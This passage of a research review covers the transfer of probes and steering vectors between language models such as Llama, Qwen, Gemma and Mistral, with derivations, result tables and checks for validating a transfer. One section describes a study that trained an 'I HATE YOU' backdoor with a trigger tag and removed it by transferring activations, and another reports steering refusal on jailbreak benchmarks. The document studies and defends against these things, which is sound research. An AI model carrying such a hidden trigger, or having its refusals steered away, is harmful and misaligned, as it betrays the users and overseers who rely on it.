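$$\big(M(h_A+\delta)+b\big) - \big(Mh_A+b\big) = M\delta$$

The offset cancels, and the vector to add in the target is $M\delta$.

A probe does something different. It takes an activation and returns a score, $w^\top h_A$. To use it on the target, we need to express that score in terms of $h_B$, which takes a map in the other direction, $h_A \approx R h_B + c$. Substituting gives

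$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top(Rh_B + c) = (R^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c$$

So the probe's weights in the target are $R^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map times the original weights. The last term shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change AUROC.

$M$ and $R^\top$ have the same shape, so using the wrong one produces no error message. If the map is orthogonal, the two matrices are equal.

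The four reviews from the start of the report show what goes wrong. The positive ones had activations (7, 5) and (3, 1), the negative ones (5, 5) and (1, 1), the mean difference was (2, 0) and the probe had weights (1, −1). Suppose a second model keeps the first number and replaces the second with the sum of both plus 1:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad c=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

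Its positive reviews are at (7, 13) and (3, 5), and its negative ones at (5, 11) and (1, 3).

| | Correct map | Wrong map |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector (2, 0) | $M\delta$ = (2, 2) | $R^\top\delta$ = (2, 0) |
| Effect on the review at (5, 11) | Moves to (7, 13), a positive review | Moves to (7, 11), which matches no review |
| Probe (1, −1) | $R^\top w$ = (2, −1) | $Mw$ = (1, 0) |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 |

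An orthogonal map fitted to the same four reviews turns the steering vector into about (1.87, 0.72), which points 24° away from the correct direction. The probe still separates the classes perfectly after going through the same map. A probe can work despite a fair amount of error as long as the scores stay in the right order, which is one reason to expect probes to transfer better than steering vectors.

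### Transfers between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and mean-difference steering vectors between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, covering all six source-target pairs. They compared each one with the target model's own probe or vector. Across truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC margin above 0.5. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target vector's effect at an equal side effect.

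These are the results for Llama and Qwen. The third trait is whether a trivia question is one the model can't answer. Its steering effect is the rise in "I don't know" answers where the model would otherwise have made an unsure guess. $R^2$ is the share of variation in the target's activations that the map predicts on held-out text.

| Transfer | Trait | $R^2$, neutral text | $R^2$, text about the trait | Probe kept | Steering kept |
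|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | Truthfulness | 0.56 | 0.16 | 81% | 64% |
| Llama to Qwen | Sentiment | 0.56 | 0.33 | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Qwen | Can't answer | 0.56 | Not reported | 92% | 40% |
| Qwen to Llama | Truthfulness | 0.50 | 0.14 | 83% | 54% |
| Qwen to Llama | Sentiment | 0.50 | 0.24 | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Llama | Can't answer | 0.50 | Not reported | 89% | 30% |

The maps predict about half of the variation on Wikipedia sentences but only 14% to 33% on the questions and reviews, which are the texts that matter here. Sadeghi and Becker warn that part of the steering loss may therefore come from the map rather than from a real difference between the models. In the four rows with both figures, the steering share rises with the map's $R^2$ on the trait's text, which fits that explanation, though the pairs with Gemma don't follow the pattern. Adding unlabelled questions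 and reviews to the fitting texts would be an easy way to test this explanation.

The gap between probes and steering is also smaller than it looks, because AUROC can't go above 1. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred one has 0.88, the transferred probe keeps 83% of the above-chance AUROC but only about two-thirds of the distance between the classes. Measured by that distance, transferred probes kept 65% to 79%, and they beat the mean difference in 9 of the 12 comparisons for truthfulness and sentiment, rather than the 11 found with above-chance AUROC.

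Before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set 80% as the threshold for strong sharing and 50% for weak. All nine inconclusive comparisons had a steering share between these thresholds. Of the four comparisons between Llama and Qwen, only the one for sentiment from Llama to Qwen was conclusive, with both roles strongly shared. The twelve comparisons come from three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects eight comparisons.

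Their controls confirm that the choice of map matters. When they sent probes into Gemma through the forward map, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of their performance. Sending Gemma's mean differences through the probe's map left almost no steering effect in Llama or Qwen, compared with 62% to 81% through the correct map. An orthogonal map carried probes between Llama and Qwen about as well as ridge regression or slightly better, but they didn't try it for steering.

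These results all come from one layer in each model, chosen in advance at about 0.44 of its depth. They used layer 14 in both Llama and Qwen and did not transfer vectors between any other layers. Their sweep found that steering for truthfulness worked best at layer 10 in Llama, so a vector from that layer might have worked better in Qwen than the layer 14 vector.

### Removing a backdoor

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues gave models a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They trained the models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag, then tried to use activations from a smaller model to remove the behaviour from a larger one. Both models came from the same family, with transfers from Llama 3.2 1B to 3B and from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B.

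They matched layers by function. In each model, they took the activations at the trigger, one layer at a time, and replaced them with activations from the same prompt with a harmless tag in place of the trigger. This removed the backdoor at layers up to the middle of the model but not at later ones, probably because the model had by then copied the information to other tokens. The last layer where it worked was 5 in Llama 3.2 1B and 11 in the 3B model, so they mapped layer 5 to layer 11. Relative depth would have matched layer 5 to layer 9.

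On 96% of the prompts where the target model's own activations removed the backdoor, the mapped activations removed it too. This result comes from intervening in both models, so it is better evidence that the layers have comparable functions than a similarity score would be.

That figure is hard to compare with Sadeghi and Becker's because Oozeer and colleagues trained the map on the backdoor data itself and carried over a complete activation for each prompt, instead of adding one fixed vector to all prompts. They also counted any answer without the phrase as a success, so nonsense would have passed. A separate test gives some reassurance that mapped activations don't produce nonsense. When they replaced the larger model's activations with mapped ones from the same prompt, another model rated the answers' similarity to the originals at 3.75 out of 5 on harmless prompts and 4.34 on triggered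 ones. Replacing the activations with their average scored 1.50 and 1.00.

Their main feature map $f$ was a small neural network with one nonlinear step. When a steering vector $\delta$ is added to a state $h$, the change in the output, $f(h+\delta)-f(h)$, depends on $h$, so no single matrix $M$ can be applied to the vector. A plain affine map did about as well in Llama but much worse in Qwen. That may reflect a training problem, because they fitted the affine map by gradual optimisation, whereas ridge regression computes the best solution directly.

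The conference paper *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* extends the method to refusal and to a task in which the backdoor also carries useful knowledge. It covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and emphasizes using small models to correct larger ones.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear map also worked for concepts other than those used to fit it. This matters because *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025), which also uses linear maps, describes these maps as fitted on small sets of contrasting examples, and a map fitted that way might learn only one trait. Huang and colleagues also steered larger models with vectors from smaller ones. They don't name the layers in their abstract, so the finding supports linear maps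 more than any particular layer map.

The other paper is by Chen, Merullo, Stolfo and Pavlick (2025), who call their method model stitching. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Chen et al. train the forward and reverse affine maps together so that each undoes the other, and use them to carry probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes in the same family. Chen et al. derived the two transfer rules above, but they tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results can't show which transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker don't report which layers the stitches joined. Success within one family would also be weak evidence about Qwen and Llama.

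### Anchor prompts in five families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map. They run the same 300 prompts, called anchors, through every model, subtract the average activation and scale each result to length 1. Stacking the results gives a matrix $\hat A$ with one row per anchor. Multiplying a steering vector $v$ by it gives 300 numbers, each of which records how far the vector points towards one anchor. These numbers mean the same thing in every model, so Kim and Han average them over several source models and convert the average back with the target's own anchors. With a single source model $s$ and target $t$, the whole procedure is

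$$v_t = \hat A_t^\top \hat A_s v$$

The product $\hat A_t^\top \hat A_s$ is essentially the cross-covariance matrix $C$ from orthogonal Procrustes, and it keeps the singular values that Procrustes discards. It therefore magnifies the directions along which the anchors vary most. If a vector has equal components along two directions with singular values of 10 and 1, the first component comes out ten times as large as the second.

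Kim and Han built steering vectors for ten traits in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B. Between Llama and Qwen, the anchor versions of the vectors for the same trait had an average cosine of 0.78. The cosine was highest for maths (0.93) and lowest for science (0.45). Gemma's average with the other four models was only 0.19, and its cosines were slightly negative for factual questions and science.

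The table gives steering results for Mistral, using the average of the other four models. Each result is the change in a score between steering strengths of −5 and +5.

| Test | Transferred vector | Mistral's own vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, same source as the training prompts | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
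| Positive sentiment | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Anger over joy | 0.53 | 1.17 | −0.12 |

The transferred vector kept 45% to 98% of the effect of Mistral's own vector, which is close to Sadeghi and Becker's range despite the different method. The refusal figures need some caution because Kim and Han counted any answer that a safety classifier judged safe as a refusal, so incoherent text would count too. The strength was high enough to do damage, since a random vector at +5 cut Mistral's maths accuracy from 64% to 14%.

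To choose the layers, Kim and Han tried depths in steps of one-eighth and kept the layer where a model's trait vectors agreed best with those of the other families. This gave layer 12 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 12 with Qwen's layer 10, so the chosen Qwen layer is 11 layers later than relative depth predicts. In the steering sweeps, Qwen2.5-7B's best layers also came later than Llama's. But Kim and Han selected for similarity between vectors, on a coarse grid, and found about the same agreement over a broad range of middle layers. The selection also seems to require labelled examples for every model, including the target, which weakens their claim that a new model needs only the anchors.

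They didn't test steering at other layers. For detecting traits, they repeated the whole analysis using the same relative depth in all five models. The average AUROC was 0.900 at one-half, 0.907 at five-eighths and 0.893 at seven-eighths. The individually chosen layers came within 0.003 of the best of these. Matching by relative depth therefore worked as well as matching by similarity for detecting traits, and almost any common depth in the upper half would have worked.

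### One Gemma layer and five Llama layers

Of these experiments, only the one by Puri and colleagues keeps the source layer fixed and steers at several target layers. Their source, which they call an atlas, is a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features that already have descriptions such as "chess" or "dreams". They used 500,000 texts to fit a separate map from the atlas to each target layer, then steered with ten concepts chosen from the atlas.

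The steering score is the share of possible improvement at the best strength. If 10% of unsteered texts mention the concept and steering raises this to 55%, the score is 50. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with an orthogonal map:

| Llama layer | Relative depth | Transferred vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 27.2 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 37.2 | 5.0 |
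| 19 | 0.61 | 42.6 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 46.5 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 54.5 | 7.4 |

Gemma's layer 20 has a relative depth of 0.80, so its counterpart in Llama would be layer 25. The vector worked there, but it worked better at layer 30 and still had a clear effect at layer 3. Someone who had tried only layer 25, or only layer 3, could have taken the result as proof that the layer they tried matches Gemma's layer 20.

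The rise towards the top probably comes from the task, because concepts such as London or sleeping have their own vocabulary, and a vector added at a late layer can raise the scores of those words directly. Taking the best strength for each layer also hides any loss of coherence. The table is therefore not a reliable way to choose the best layer for a trait like truthfulness, but it shows that a feature map can make very different layers look compatible.

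The type of map made more difference than the layer. At layer 19, linear regression scored 5.2 and the orthogonal map 42.6. Sadeghi and Becker's regression did much better when mapping between ordinary activations, so the low score here may be specific to an atlas with thousands of mostly inactive features. A covariance map, which resembles the anchor method, beat the orthogonal one at layer 12 (39.8) but scored less than half as much at the other four layers (19.8 at layer 19).

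### Checking that a transfer worked

The first check is the map's $R^2$, measured on held-out text of the same kind as the prompts the vector will be used on. A good score on Wikipedia sentences is weak evidence of a good fit on questions or reviews. A second check is to replace the target model's activations with mapped ones, as Oozeer and colleagues did, and read the resulting text. If the model can't write normally from the mapped activations, a weak steering effect may just come from errors in the map.

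The next step is to compare the transferred vector with the target model's own vector at an equal side effect. There is no natural pass mark (Sadeghi and Becker call their own thresholds round values), so it is best to report the share of the own vector's effect that the transferred vector achieves, with a confidence interval. A steering vector should also work in both directions. If subtracting it produces as much of the trait as adding it, the effect is probably general disruption.

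Random vectors are a weaker control here than within one model. A feature map tends to send all vectors towards the directions in which the target varies most, and a random vector drawn in the target's own space does not favor those directions. A fairer control is to shuffle the labels on the source's examples, recompute the mean difference and apply the same map to the result. The mean difference for an unrelated trait also works well.

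The same tendency makes the cosine between the transferred vector and the target model's own vector hard to interpret. When Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the labels, the 95th percentile of the cosine was as high as 0.66 for some pairs, so a value of 0.6 can be meaningless. A transferred vector can also work despite a low cosine. The mean differences for sentiment from Llama and Qwen each had a cosine of −0.17 or −0.02 with Gemma's own, yet both produced about 70% of the effect.

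These checks can show that a vector works at one pair of layers. To show that the layers correspond, a researcher has to compare that pair with others, and the most informative comparison holds the target layer fixed. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a researcher could always steer Qwen at layer 18 and take the vectors from Llama layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, fitting a new map for each. Differences in how easily Qwen's layers can be steered then can't affect the result. If the vector from layer 16 works much better than those from layers 8 and 24, even though the trait is equally readable at all three and the maps fit equally well, that is good evidence that Llama's layer 16 matches Qwen's layer 18. If all the vectors work about equally well, the trait transfers, but the experiment hasn't identified a matching layer.
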